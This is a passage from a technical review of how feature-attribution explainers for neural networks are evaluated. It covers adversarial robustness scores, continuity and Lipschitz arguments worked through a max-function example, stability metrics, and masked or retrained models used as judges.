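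This is better evidence than the pixel remnants of Carter and colleagues, described earlier, because their original network also selected the pixels in the test pictures, whereas the test photographs here were unaltered. The small changes carry information from the first network, but that information could not have helped with new photographs unless it matched something in them.

The result weakens the claim that the model is wrong. The network still mislabels the altered dog, but it does so by using a pattern that is informative in ordinary photographs. Its output is erratic only if we judge by which pictures look alike to people. A faithful attribution would have to credit that pattern and would probably look like noise. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Forcing a mask to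 be smooth may therefore hide part of what the network uses, along with the quirks.

But the argument does not extend easily to greyed photographs, because the experiment concerns patterns that occur in the training data, and grey patches mostly do not. Ilyas and colleagues allow that some adversarial examples have other causes, and cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that a new network could not learn to classify from. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the broader interpretation and looks beyond training on labelled data. It grants, however, that the theory explains well why adversarial examples exist and why they transfer between models.

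Testing whether an effect transfers between networks is a rough way to tell a learned pattern from a quirk. An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to features that all the networks learned from similar data. They found that the kinds of network that learned most from the relabelled photographs were also the most easily fooled by examples made for another network. Nakkiran's unlearnable examples did not transfer. An evaluator could apply the same mask to several separately trained networks. If only one responds, the cause is more likely to be a quirk of that network. If all respond, they may share a learned pattern, but they may also all tend to treat grey as background.

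### Adversarial search as a score

Hsieh and colleagues use adversarial search to grade explainers, which avoids the need for a replacement value. The explainer names a set of relevant features, S_r. The evaluator then looks for the smallest change to those features alone that alters the predicted label:

Robustness-S_r = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with δ = 0 outside S_r.

A low value is good, because a small change to the important features should be enough to change the model's prediction. The evaluator also computes the value for all the other features, where a high value is good.

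For example, a model outputs "yes" when 3x₁ + x₂ − 3 is positive, and the input is (2, 1), where the expression equals 4. To change the output to "no", x₁ alone must fall by just over 4/3, or about 1.33, while x₂ alone must fall by just over 4. An explainer that names x₁ therefore scores 1.33, and one that names x₂ scores 4.

The method corrects one of the errors in the earlier bird example. Model 3 outputs "bird" if it detects either a body or a grey patch, so greying the body has no effect. An adversarial search can instead fill the body with leaves, which changes the label, so an explainer that names the body gets credit. But model 2 outputs "bird" if it detects either a body or a leafy background. Changing only one of them can't alter the label, so an explainer that names only the body gets the worst possible score even though it is half right.

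Hsieh and colleagues also built an explainer, Greedy-AS, that chooses features to optimise these scores. They compared it with other explainers on 100 random examples per dataset, adding up each score over sets of different sizes. These are some of the ImageNet results, with arrows showing whether higher or lower is better. For the deletion area, they replaced pixels with random values.

| Explainer | Robustness-S_r ↓ | Score for the other features ↑ | Deletion area ↓ |
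|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | **43.97** | **31.62** | 219.52 |
| Gradient map | 45.53 | 27.13 | 276.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 46.28 | 26.01 | 256.51 |
| SHAP | 60.02 | 18.25 | **143.27** |
| Fong and Vedaldi's masks | 158.01 | 21.56 | 615.13 |
| Random ranking | 56.11 | 17.98 | 314.82 |

SHAP scores by far the best on the deletion test but does worse than a random ranking on Robustness-S_r. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that its deletion score comes from adversarial artefacts, which are features that are easy to exploit but meaningless to people. They infer this partly from how noisy SHAP's maps look, which is a judgment of plausibility. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a noisy map may still be accurate.

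The plain gradient map does almost as well as Greedy-AS. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that this is because it needs no replacement value, but the score may also favour it by design. In a linear model whose output is m above the decision threshold, the smallest change to the features in a set S that alters the label has length m / ‖w_S‖, where w_S is the list of weights for those features. Choosing the features with the largest weights minimises this length, and a gradient map ranks features by the size of their weights, so no explainer can beat it on such a model. Networks are often close to linear over short distances, and the search that Hsieh and colleagues used also follows gradients.

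The score therefore measures how sensitive the prediction is to a feature, which can differ from how much the feature contributed. For a handwritten 7, it gives credit to black pixels at the upper left, because turning them white would make the digit look like a 9. Hsieh and colleagues consider this an advantage over tests that use black as the replacement value.

Robustness-S_r still relies on the model's predictions to judge explanations. It uses adversarial examples instead of grey patches, and these are the inputs that networks are best known for getting wrong with high confidence. If a quirk in the network lets a tiny change to the sky alter the label, an explainer that highlights the sky gets an excellent score. Whether that score is justified depends on whether the explanation is meant to cover such quirks. The score also depends on how easily the network can be fooled in general,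 so differences in score between differently trained models are weak evidence about the explainers.

The search adds its own uncertainty, because finding the true minimum for a modern network is intractable and a search gives only an upper bound. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, point out that a failed search does not prove that no adversarial example exists. If the true minimum is 1.0 for one explainer's features and 1.2 for another's, but the search finds only 1.5 and 1.3, the worse explainer ranks higher. Optimising the score also takes a lot of computation. They report that Greedy-AS can need more than 50,000 searches for a single explanation.

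Fel and colleagues instead calculate guaranteed limits on the network's outputs for all changes up to a chosen size. If the lower limit for the predicted class is at least as high as the upper limit for every other class, none of these changes produces an adversarial example. If the limits overlap, an adversarial example may or may not exist, because the limits can be wider than the network's actual range of outputs.

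## When nearby inputs get different explanations

An explainer gets a poor continuity score when it gives different attributions to similar inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues blamed the network when this happened with their photographs, and Rahnama blames the model when it happens near a decision boundary. But even in a model with two features, an attribution can change completely when the output does not change and the explainer makes no mistake.

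### A model with a corner

Suppose a model outputs the larger of two positive numbers, f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂). The inputs a = (1.00, 0.99) and b = (0.99, 1.00) are about 0.014 apart, and the output is 1.00 for both. The model satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 1, because moving an input never changes the larger coordinate by more than the distance moved. If the model answers "yes" whenever the output is above 0.5, both inputs are far from the decision boundary. Three explainers have very different continuity ratios for this pair.

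| Explainer | Attribution at a | Attribution at b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| Shapley values, with 0 for an absent feature | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 1 |
| The same attribution for every input | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

The gradient at a is (1, 0) because the first feature is larger, and a tiny change to the smaller one doesn't affect the output. At b the second feature is larger, so the gradient is (0, 1). Between a and b, the attribution changes by √2 and the input by 0.01 × √2, a ratio of 100. For the Shapley values at a, the first feature adds 1.00 when it comes first and 0.01 when it joins the second, for an average of 0.505. The second feature adds 0.99 when it comes first and nothing when it joins the first, for an average of 0.495.

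The continuity score is the largest ratio among all neighbours, and for the gradient it is above 100. The gradient flips when the input crosses the diagonal x₁ = x₂, which is half as far from a as b is, so neighbours just across it give ratios close to 200. The score grows without limit for inputs closer and closer to the diagonal. The Shapley ratio never exceeds about 1.14 for any two positive inputs.

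Both gradients are still correct, since each one gives the effect of a tiny change to each feature. They are a poor guide to larger changes, though, because raising the second feature of a by 0.02 raises the output by 0.01 even though its gradient is zero. The Shapley values compare each feature with zero, and nearly equal credit is right for that comparison because either feature alone would produce almost the whole output. The constant attribution can be inaccurate despite its perfect score. At (1.00, 0.10) it is still (0.5, 0.5), while the Shapley values are (0.95, 0.05).

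The example also counts against Rahnama's Lipschitz diagnosis, even in the weaker form that L is large, because L is 1 here. A gradient map is unstable when the gradient changes quickly, whether or not the output does. Conversely, the invented model f(x₁, x₂) = 1000x₁ has a steep output, but its gradient is (1000, 0) everywhere, so a gradient map gets a perfect score of 0. Its Shapley values are (1000x₁, 0), and their continuity score is 1000. The diagnosis works better for the explainers in Rahnama's taxonomy, which leaves out gradient methods.

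### What a smooth output guarantees

If an explainer works by removing features, a smooth model does guarantee some stability. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, proved this for several such explainers. Their definitions concern random pairs of inputs from the data that are at most r apart. A model is *probabilistically Lipschitz* with constant L if, for such pairs,

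P(|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖) ≥ 1 − α.

This allows a network to have a few steep places, as long as pairs that break the limit make up no more than a share α of the total. The *astuteness* of an explainer g is the matching probability for attributions:

P(‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖).

An astuteness of 1 means that no nearby pair has a continuity ratio above λ.

Khan and colleagues' main result is that if the model meets the first condition, the astuteness of exact Shapley values is at least 1 − β for λ = 2√d · L, where d is the number of features and β ≥ α. Each Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs. If the input moves by a distance t, each output moves by at most Lt, so each difference changes by at most 2Lt. The factor √d comes from combining the changes for all d features into one length. They derive the same λ for explainers that remove one feature at a time.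 For RISE, which averages the output over random masks that keep the feature, they derive half that λ, but only if every pair meets the Lipschitz condition.

The theorem limits the max model's Shapley ratio to 2√2, about 2.83, and the true limit of 1.14 is well below that. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, so the gradient's ratio of 100 does not contradict it. The guarantee weakens as the number of features grows. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 pixel values, so λ is about 776 times L if each value is a feature, but about 9 times L if the features are 20 superpixels.

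The theorem partly supports Rahnama. If exact Shapley values have a ratio above 2√d · L, the model must be steeper than L somewhere among the inputs on which SHAP ran it. But those include inputs with features removed, and the model may be that steep only on them. Suppose a model outputs 0.9 for all ordinary inputs in some neighbourhood. With the second feature removed, it outputs 0.9 if x₁ is above 0.8 and 0.1 otherwise. It outputs 0.5 with the first feature removed and 0.1 with both removed. As x₁ goes from 0.79 to 0.81, the Shapley values jump from (0.2, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.2), a ratio of about 28, although the output on ordinary inputs stays at 0.9.

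Khan and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the data distribution also covers masked inputs and by allowing β to be larger than α. They state that β approaches α when masked inputs are rare in the data, but this is little reassurance in practice because SHAP runs the model on masked inputs however rare they are.

The experiments used a four-layer network trained with a strong limit on L, a weak limit, or no limit. The stronger the limit, the smaller the λ at which astuteness reached 1. Some of this improvement may only reflect scale. Dividing a model's output by 10 also divides L, the Shapley values, and their continuity score by 10, but the ranking of the features still changes as much between nearby inputs as it did before.

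### Curvature and gradient maps

The stability of a gradient map depends on how sharply the model's function bends. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) analysed this by considering all inputs that share one output value. With two features, these inputs usually form a curve, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. As an input moves along the curve, the output stays the same and the gradient turns as fast as the curve bends.

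With more features the curve becomes a surface, and they proved the following limit for two nearby points p and q on it:

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ κ · D(p, q) ≤ βC · D(p, q).

Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, D is the distance along the surface, κ is the largest curvature in the area and C depends on the network's weights. The proof applies to networks that use the softplus function, log(1 + e^(βt)) / β, which rounds off the corner that a ReLU unit has at zero, where the curvature is infinite. The symbol β, unrelated to the probability above, controls how sharply the units bend, with smaller values making a gentler bend.

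In the max model, the contour for an output of 1.00 runs up from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and then left to (0, 1). The inputs a and b lie on either side of the corner, so the gradient turns through a right angle between them. The distance between them is 0.02 along the contour and 0.014 in a straight line. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that this difference can be much larger on a strongly curved surface, so two inputs that look almost identical may be far apart along it.

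They also showed that someone can choose how the false explanation looks. They took two ImageNet photographs and made barely visible changes to one until its attribution map resembled the other's, while keeping the output of VGG-16, an image classifier, nearly constant. They did this for 100 pairs with each of six explainers. No label changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. In one case, the altered picture's map displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated". An optimiser found these worst cases, so they do not show how often ordinary noise has such an effect.

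Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the network's curvature is an important cause, but they repair the explainer. They keep the network's ReLU units for predictions and replace them with softplus units only when computing the explanation. The max model can be written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With softplus and β = 1, close to the value they recommend, the gradient is about (0.5025, 0.4975) at a and the reverse at b. The ratio falls from 100 to 0.5, but the explanation now gives the two inputs almost equal weight, even though the model's output is simply the larger one.

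However, the smoothed function outputs 1.69 at input a instead of 1.00, so its gradient describes a different model. At (1.00, 0.50), it gives the second feature an attribution of 0.38, although the original output would not change until that feature had doubled. The smoothed attribution may suit someone interested in large changes, but it would mislead someone checking what the network computes at that exact input.

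SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input, has a similar effect to softplus smoothing. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent for a one-layer network if SmoothGrad averages over enough copies with a suitable type of noise. In their tests, both methods made deliberate manipulation harder. SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while softplus smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass.

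### Instability that begins in the explainer

In other cases the explainer alone causes the instability. Khan and colleagues note that LIME has an optional step for tabular data that sorts each feature's values into bins. Two inputs whose values fall in the same bins get the same explanation, but two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin's edge may get completely different ones. This can happen no matter how smooth the model is.

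Many explainers also use random samples, so they give a different explanation each time they run. The continuity score exaggerates this variation because it divides by the distance between the inputs. If two runs on the same input typically differ by 0.05, two inputs 0.001 apart will have a ratio of about 50 even if the model's output is constant.

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) isolated this source by running each explainer 50 times on the same input and model, which gave each feature a distribution of attributions. Their score, k-stability, is the number of top-ranked features whose distributions overlap so little that their order is reliable. They compared the scores of SHAP and LIME for random forests on four datasets. SHAP scored at least as high as LIME on every input in two datasets, and on 74 and 96 per cent of inputs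 in the others.

The input and the model stay the same between runs, so the variation must come from the explainer. The model still affects k-stability, because features of nearly equal importance are hard to rank. When Conti and colleagues put more features into the same range of importance, the score fell. In the max example, the Shapley values at a differ by only 0.01, so a little sampling noise would reverse their order. A low score can therefore mean that the model relies about equally on several features.

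In experiments that also changed the input, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that explainers that query the model on altered inputs tended to be less stable than gradient methods, the opposite of the order in the max example. When they added noise to handwritten digits, the network's probability for its predicted class barely changed, but LIME's explanations sometimes changed dramatically. They attribute this to LIME's use of a few large superpixels, but its random sampling may also have contributed. Rerunning LIME on the unaltered digits would have shown how much its explanations vary from sampling alone.

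### Scores that allow for changes in the model

Agarwal and colleagues propose comparing the change in an explanation with the change in the model's behaviour. Their *relative output stability* is the largest value, among neighbours with the same label, of

‖(g(x) − g(x′)) / g(x)‖ / max(‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, ε).

The numerator is the proportional change in the attribution, calculated feature by feature. In the denominator, h gives the model's logits and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high value means the explanation is unstable. Two related scores replace the change in logits with the proportional change in the input or in the network's internal representation, such as a hidden layer's activations.

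An explainer that follows an erratic model should do better on these scores, because a large change in the model increases the denominator. The max example shows a problem with using the output. If the output is the logit, it is the same for a and b, so the denominator falls to ε. The Shapley values changed by about 2.8 per cent, so their score is 0.028 / ε. That is 283 if ε is 0.0001 and 28,300 if ε is 0.000001, so an arbitrary constant determines the result. The gradient's score is undefined, because the formula divides by its attribution at a, which includes a zero.

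The version based on internal representations can detect a change in the model. A small network can compute the max with the hidden units ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂). Their values are 0.01 and 0.99 at a, and 0 and 1.00 at b. The first unit changes by 100 per cent, so the Shapley values get a very low instability score of 0.028. But a mirror-image network with the units ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁) gives the same outputs, and its first unit is zero at a, so the proportional change is undefined. The score therefore depends on how a network is built as well as on what it computes.

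Agarwal and colleagues tested the scores on three datasets of personal records, using 100 test points with 50 neighbours each. SmoothGrad was the most stable of seven explainers when they compared explanations with the model's outputs or representations. SmoothGrad averages over neighbours, so its stability is expected and does not show that its attributions are more accurate.

In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Tan instead tests whether the explanation and the prediction react to the same features. The evaluator divides a picture into superpixels and applies 5,000 random masks, recording for each one how much the model's confidence changed and how closely the new attribution's feature ranking matches the original. Adding up the results gives each superpixel's effect on the prediction and its effect on the explanation. The score is the rank correlation between these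 two sets of effects, and 1 is the best value.

The gradient does very well on this test in the max example, with a score of 1. Removing the first feature of a changes the output from 1.00 to 0.99 and flips the gradient, while removing the second changes neither, so the prediction and the explanation change in response to the same feature. An explainer that always returned the same attribution would no longer get a perfect score, because its attribution would not change when a feature was removed.

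Yet a correct ranking and its exact reverse get the same score. If an explainer multiplied every attribution by −1, the rank correlation between its original and new attributions would not change for any mask, so its score would not change either. Tan also admits that the masks create unfamiliar inputs. The changes are not small, since the masking rate was 0.8, and the test again relies on the model as an oracle. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the layers, scored 0.609 on handwritten digits and −0.012 on CIFAR-10. Tan used a different network for each dataset, so the drop may be due to the explainer, the network or the network's response to masks.

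### Neighbours with matching outputs

*Rethinking Robustness* tries to remove the model's influence by choosing neighbours that the model treats alike. An input x′ counts as similar to x if it is within a distance ρ and the logit of the predicted class differs by at most δ:

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ.

The score is the average distance between the attributions of an input x and those of similar inputs, and lower is better. Ordinary noise does not reliably produce similar inputs because it often changes the label. Adding random values of up to 0.05 to one image's pixels changed the label of about half the copies, and raising the limit to 0.06 changed the label of 85 per cent. The researchers therefore trained a separate image generator for each picture to produce the similar inputs.

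They tested the score on a well-trained and a badly trained network for each of three datasets. The accuracies were 99.1 and 69.0 per cent for handwritten digits, 83.9 and 56.9 per cent for CIFAR-10, and 94.5 and 76.5 per cent for chest X-rays. An older sensitivity score, which compares an input with nearby training points that have the same predicted label, ranked explainers differently for the two networks:

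- For the digits, SmoothGrad was second with the good network and first with the bad one.
- For CIFAR-10, integrated gradients rose from last place to fourth.
- For the X-rays, guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back, fell from third to last.

The new score ranked the explainers in the same order for both networks. *Rethinking Robustness* presents this as evidence that the score measures the explainer independently of the model. The older score's ranking changed between networks, which shows that an explainer's position can depend on the model. But the new ranking could also stay the same because the score uses the absolute distance between attributions, which favors explainers that produce small numbers on any network, regardless of their quality. An explainer that always returned zeros would always come first.

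The matching is also loose. The researchers set δ to 5.0. In a two-class model, if the other logit stays at 0, a fall from 6 to 1 lowers the probability from 99.8 to 73 per cent. The generator's training penalty, as printed, disappears only when the logit has fallen by at least δ, so it pushes the outputs apart rather than together.

Requiring outputs to match more closely would not solve the underlying problem, because the max example satisfies the definition even with δ = 0. The outputs at a and b are identical, and the inputs are 0.014 apart. The gradient changes by 1.41, the Shapley values change by 0.014, and the constant attribution does not change. An evaluator using this score would still blame the gradient for a correct change. Ju and colleagues' point that equal labels do not imply equal reasoning therefore applies to equal logits too.

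Another result in *Rethinking Robustness* suggests that stability and accuracy can diverge. SmoothGrad was the second most stable explainer but had the lowest fidelity. Fidelity measures how well the attributions of random sets of features correlate with the drop in output when those features are removed. Integrated gradients did poorly on stability but better on fidelity. However, the fidelity test replaced half the pixels of each digit, so the model's response to unfamiliar inputs may have affected this comparison.

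### Changing the model while keeping the explainer

An evaluator can also apply one explainer to several models and see whether the model affects how stable its explanations are. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (April 2026). They used leave-one-out, which scores each word by deleting it, on six language models that classified film reviews and news articles. They altered the texts by adding typing errors, deleting or reordering words, substituting synonyms, and translating into German and back. Their *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the most important word changed.

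| Model | Flip rate, all cases | Flip rate, label unchanged | Cases with label unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.475 | 0.471 | 99.2% |
| RoBERTa | 0.465 | 0.465 | 100.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.147 | 0.125 | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.150 | 0.133 | 96.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.119 | 0.105 | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.083 | 0.075 | 98.5% |

BERT and RoBERTa are older and much smaller than the other four. Zhang and colleagues conclude that changed predictions do not explain the instability. They are right, because BERT's label changed in only 0.8 per cent of cases, which could account for very few of the flips. They stress that BERT's flip rate stayed near 0.47 when they excluded those cases, but this is weaker evidence and hardly tests the conclusion, because removing so few cases could not have moved the rate outside the range from about 0.471 to 0.479.

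The differences between models are large, and they support Rahnama's central point. The same explainer would get a poor score on BERT and a good one on Llama 70B. But a low flip rate may result from how the procedure breaks ties, which is to pick the leftmost of the top-ranked words. If a model were so confident that deleting any single word left its probability unchanged, every word would get an importance of zero. The first word would then always rank first, and the explanation would look perfectly stable.

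Some flips are also unavoidable, because if the evaluator deletes the most important word, a correct explanation must rank a different word highest. The printed formula compares the positions of words, so deleting an earlier word could count as a flip even if the same word still ranks highest. For BERT and RoBERTa together, the flip rate was 0.834 after word deletion but no more than 0.030 after synonym substitution or back-translation. The overall averages therefore depend heavily on how often each type of alteration is used.

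Zhang and colleagues also compared leave-one-out with LIME on 180 altered film-review cases, using BERT. LIME's flip rate was higher, at 0.744 compared with 0.589 for leave-one-out, and they took this as a sign that BERT is the source of the instability. But LIME also works by removing words, and its random sampling adds more instability. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that model size and design changed together in their main comparison, and that a stable explanation may be consistently misleading.

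Changing the model can reverse which of two explainers is more astute. Khan and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on four datasets, using ready-made models from a public benchmark. LIME was more astute on all four when the model was a neural network, but SHAP was more astute on three of the four when it was a logistic regression. A claim that one is more stable is therefore incomplete without the model it applies to.

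### Changing the explainer while keeping the model

The choice of explainer can also change which model appears more stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026) reported such a case with chest X-rays in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They trained three image networks to distinguish healthy lungs from four kinds of disease or abnormality. They kept most of each network fixed at first, then fine-tuned it by letting more layers change. They compared each network's attributions for the same X-ray at epoch 8, before fine-tuning, and at epoch 19, near its end.

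Both explainers, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, use gradients to combine a late layer's activity maps into one heatmap. LayerCAM weights each location separately, while Grad-CAM++ gives each activity map a single weight. Elangovan and Ting mainly measured overlap, the area highlighted at both stages divided by the area highlighted at either. They also reported the correlation between the two heatmaps. Higher values in every column mean more stable heatmaps.

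| Network | LayerCAM: overlap | Grad-CAM++: overlap | LayerCAM: correlation | Grad-CAM++: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | **0.777** | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | **0.690** | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | **0.403** | **0.506** |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 ranks first under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 ranks first under Grad-CAM++. Only these two networks change places, and ResNet50V2 is last both times, although Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal. The choice of measure makes a bigger difference than the choice of explainer, since ResNet50V2 is the most stable network under both explainers when stability is measured by correlation.

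Overlap may favour heatmaps that highlight a large area. Two unrelated regions that each cover 80 per cent of a picture have an expected overlap of about 0.67, compared with about 0.18 for two that each cover 30 per cent. This could explain why InceptionV3 has both the highest overlap and the lowest correlation under LayerCAM.

The experiment keeps the input the same and changes the network, so it does not measure continuity. Elangovan and Ting used only the 2,430 of 3,354 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so corrected mistakes cannot explain the changes in the heatmaps. But a network may have learned to reach the same correct answer from different evidence, in which case a faithful heatmap should have changed.

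## Making the model a fit judge of altered inputs

Models often stay confident on inputs with parts removed, so several research groups have tried to repair the removal score. An evaluator can make the altered inputs look more ordinary or train the model on them. One recent method avoids altered inputs. Each repair removes one possible cause of a misleading score but tends to introduce another. When a repair changes the model substantially, the evaluator may no longer be grading explanations of the original model.

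### More realistic replacements

The mildest repair changes the replacement value and leaves the model as it is. In a method called inpainting, the evaluator uses a second, generative model to replace the bunting's body with plausible image content instead of grey. For text, a language model can propose replacement words. If the result looks like ordinary data, the model under study is less likely to respond strangely.

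Plausible content may include the evidence that was removed. A perch and leaves around a gap suggest a bird, so a good inpainting model may paint one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier gives "bunting" a probability of 0.90 with the bird and 0.30 without it, and that the inpainting model paints a bunting 80 per cent of the time. The average output is then 0.78, so the measured drop is 0.12 instead of 0.60. An explainer that correctly ranked the bird's body first scores poorly, although the classifier has made no mistake. Inpainting is close to the observational way of filling in features, which suits questions about the data better than questions about the model.

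A poor generator adds errors of its own. If it replaces "wonderful" in a film review with "dreadful", the predicted sentiment may reverse because of the new word rather than the loss of the old one. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways and recorded how often BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, still gave the right label. When they averaged predictions over words that a language model proposed, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method. Two simple methods did best, inserting a mask token and setting the network to ignore the removed positions. They treat higher accuracy as a sign that the altered text is more familiar to the model, but a replacement that restored the missing evidence would also raise accuracy.

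*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) objects that an evaluator who uses a generative model loses precise control over what changes. It adds that many explainers measure importance relative to a fixed replacement value, such as a black image. A test with a different replacement may therefore be biased against these explainers.

### Training on masked inputs

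Hase and colleagues prefer to change how the model is trained. They argue that, for a single trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the drop in confidence, so they reject the usual argument that nobody can tell whether the drop comes from lost information or from an unfamiliar input. They object instead that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data, when an attribution that relies on stripped inputs, as in their mask-token example, partly reflects accidents of training. They call such explanations *socially misaligned*, meaning that people take them to convey one kind of information when they convey another.

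Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a stripped copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on stripped texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between replacement methods almost disappeared.

The explainers' scores also changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the comprehensiveness of the best randomly chosen word sets fell from 55.78 to 31.62. On SNLI, LIME rose from seventh of eight explainers to fourth on sufficiency. Hase and colleagues' own search method, which they designed to optimise the scores directly, came first on SNLI with both kinds of model. Because they reran every explainer on the new models, LIME's rise may reflect better explanations as well as a model better suited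 to judging them.

Masked training also creates a new problem, because it changes which features a model uses. When the masks are random and the labels stay the same, a model minimises its loss by outputting the probability of the label given the visible features. A network that used only the bird's body will therefore learn to use the leaves when the body is missing. It becomes more like model 2 in the earlier table, which outputs "bird" if it detects either one. Removing the body then has little effect, even if the network relies heavily on the body in a complete photograph.

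### Fine-tuning for each explainer

*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) applies fine-tuning to graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds in a molecule. The evaluator removes the 10 per cent of edges ranked highest by an explainer in each training and test graph, fine-tunes the model on the reduced training graphs, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs, then repeats the process at 20 per cent, 30 per cent and so on.

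The GInX score at each level is 1 minus the accuracy, so higher is better. A second score, EdgeRank, adds up the rises in the GInX score and gives early rises more weight. A 40-point fall in accuracy contributes 0.40 if it comes with the first tenth of the edges but 0.08 if it comes with the ninth.

Amara and colleagues tested the method on artificial graphs whose label depended on whether they contained a grid or a house shape. The original model's accuracy fell when they deleted the irrelevant edges first, which should not happen if the model classifies reduced graphs reliably. After fine-tuning, accuracy no longer fell when they deleted the irrelevant edges first, but it fell sharply when they deleted the relevant ones first.

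Fine-tuning therefore dealt with the unfamiliar inputs, but the scores did not always separate good rankings from bad ones. Amara and colleagues report that a random ranking lowered accuracy about as much as the annotated one on every dataset with annotated edges except Benzene, a set of molecules. They suggest that informative edges are so strongly correlated that losing a few of them is enough to lower accuracy. If so, their finding that Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and several other explainers did no better than random is weak evidence against those explainers.

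### One copy for all explainers

When an explainer selects what to remove from the training data, the pattern of removal can reveal the label. If the explainer outlines birds accurately, it leaves bird-shaped holes, and a network trained on those pictures can learn to recognise the holes. The network's accuracy then stays high, so the explainer gets a poor score even though it outlined the birds correctly.

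*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by fine-tuning a single copy of the model on random masks and using it to grade every explainer. During grading, it removes a random part of the features that the explainer selected, but never more than β, the share of the input that the copy learned to do without. With β = 0.1 and a picture of 1,000 patches, the limit is 100 patches. If an explanation covers 400 patches and the evaluator wants to remove half of them, the test removes 100 instead of 200.

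They checked this by adding noise to an explainer's maps in steps from 0 to 100 per cent, assuming that noisier maps are worse. The table gives the rank correlation between the noise order and each test's results when the tests removed highly ranked pixels. A value of −1 is perfect, and 1 means the test reversed the order. R-Fidelity is an earlier method that also removes a random part of the explanation but does not fine-tune the model. ROAR is Hooker and colleagues' retraining test.

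| Maps and dataset | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity does best, but R-Fidelity equals it in three of the four rows, so most of the improvement seems to come from removing less of the picture. The fine-tuning and the limit help in only one row. All four tests ordered the maps perfectly when they removed the lowest-ranked pixels instead.

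This check compares an explainer only with degraded versions of itself. An evaluator choosing between LIME and SHAP needs a test that can rank different explainers, and that ability is harder to verify. The check also assumes that the original maps were good, since adding noise to a useless map does not make it worse.

On two text tasks, plain removal already ordered the explanations almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues recommend first measuring how much random masking lowers a model's accuracy, and using the simpler score if the drop is small. This check takes little compute, but LIME's rise on SNLI suggests that rankings of different explainers can still depend on how a text model was trained.

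### Building the judge into the deployed model

A fine-tuned copy may rely on different features from the original. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, remove this doubt by training the model that people use to accept masks itself. They fine-tune RoBERTa for a task, leaving half of each training batch intact and masking a random share of the words, from none to all, in the other half. Ordinary fine-tuning is not enough, because masked language models usually see only 12 or 15 per cent of words masked in pre-training and may then forget the mask token.

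Madsen and colleagues also test whether the masks an explainer chooses are familiar to the model. They record the model's internal activity on randomly masked validation texts, then run a statistical test of whether its activity on the explainer's masked texts fits the same distribution. They acknowledge that such a test can never prove that an input is familiar, but it can flag inputs that may not be.

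To grade an explainer, Madsen and colleagues mask the highest-ranked words, for example the top 10 per cent, then rerun the explainer on the masked text and mask the next 10 per cent, until no words remain. The explainer passes only if this hurts the model's performance more than masking random words does. Across 16 datasets, explainers that mask words were generally more faithful than gradient-based ones. This may be because, as they argue, training the model on masked text makes these explainers' calculations more reliable. But these explainers also use the same operation as the test, which gave leave-one-out an advantage in the experiment by Ju and colleagues.

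### Retraining from scratch

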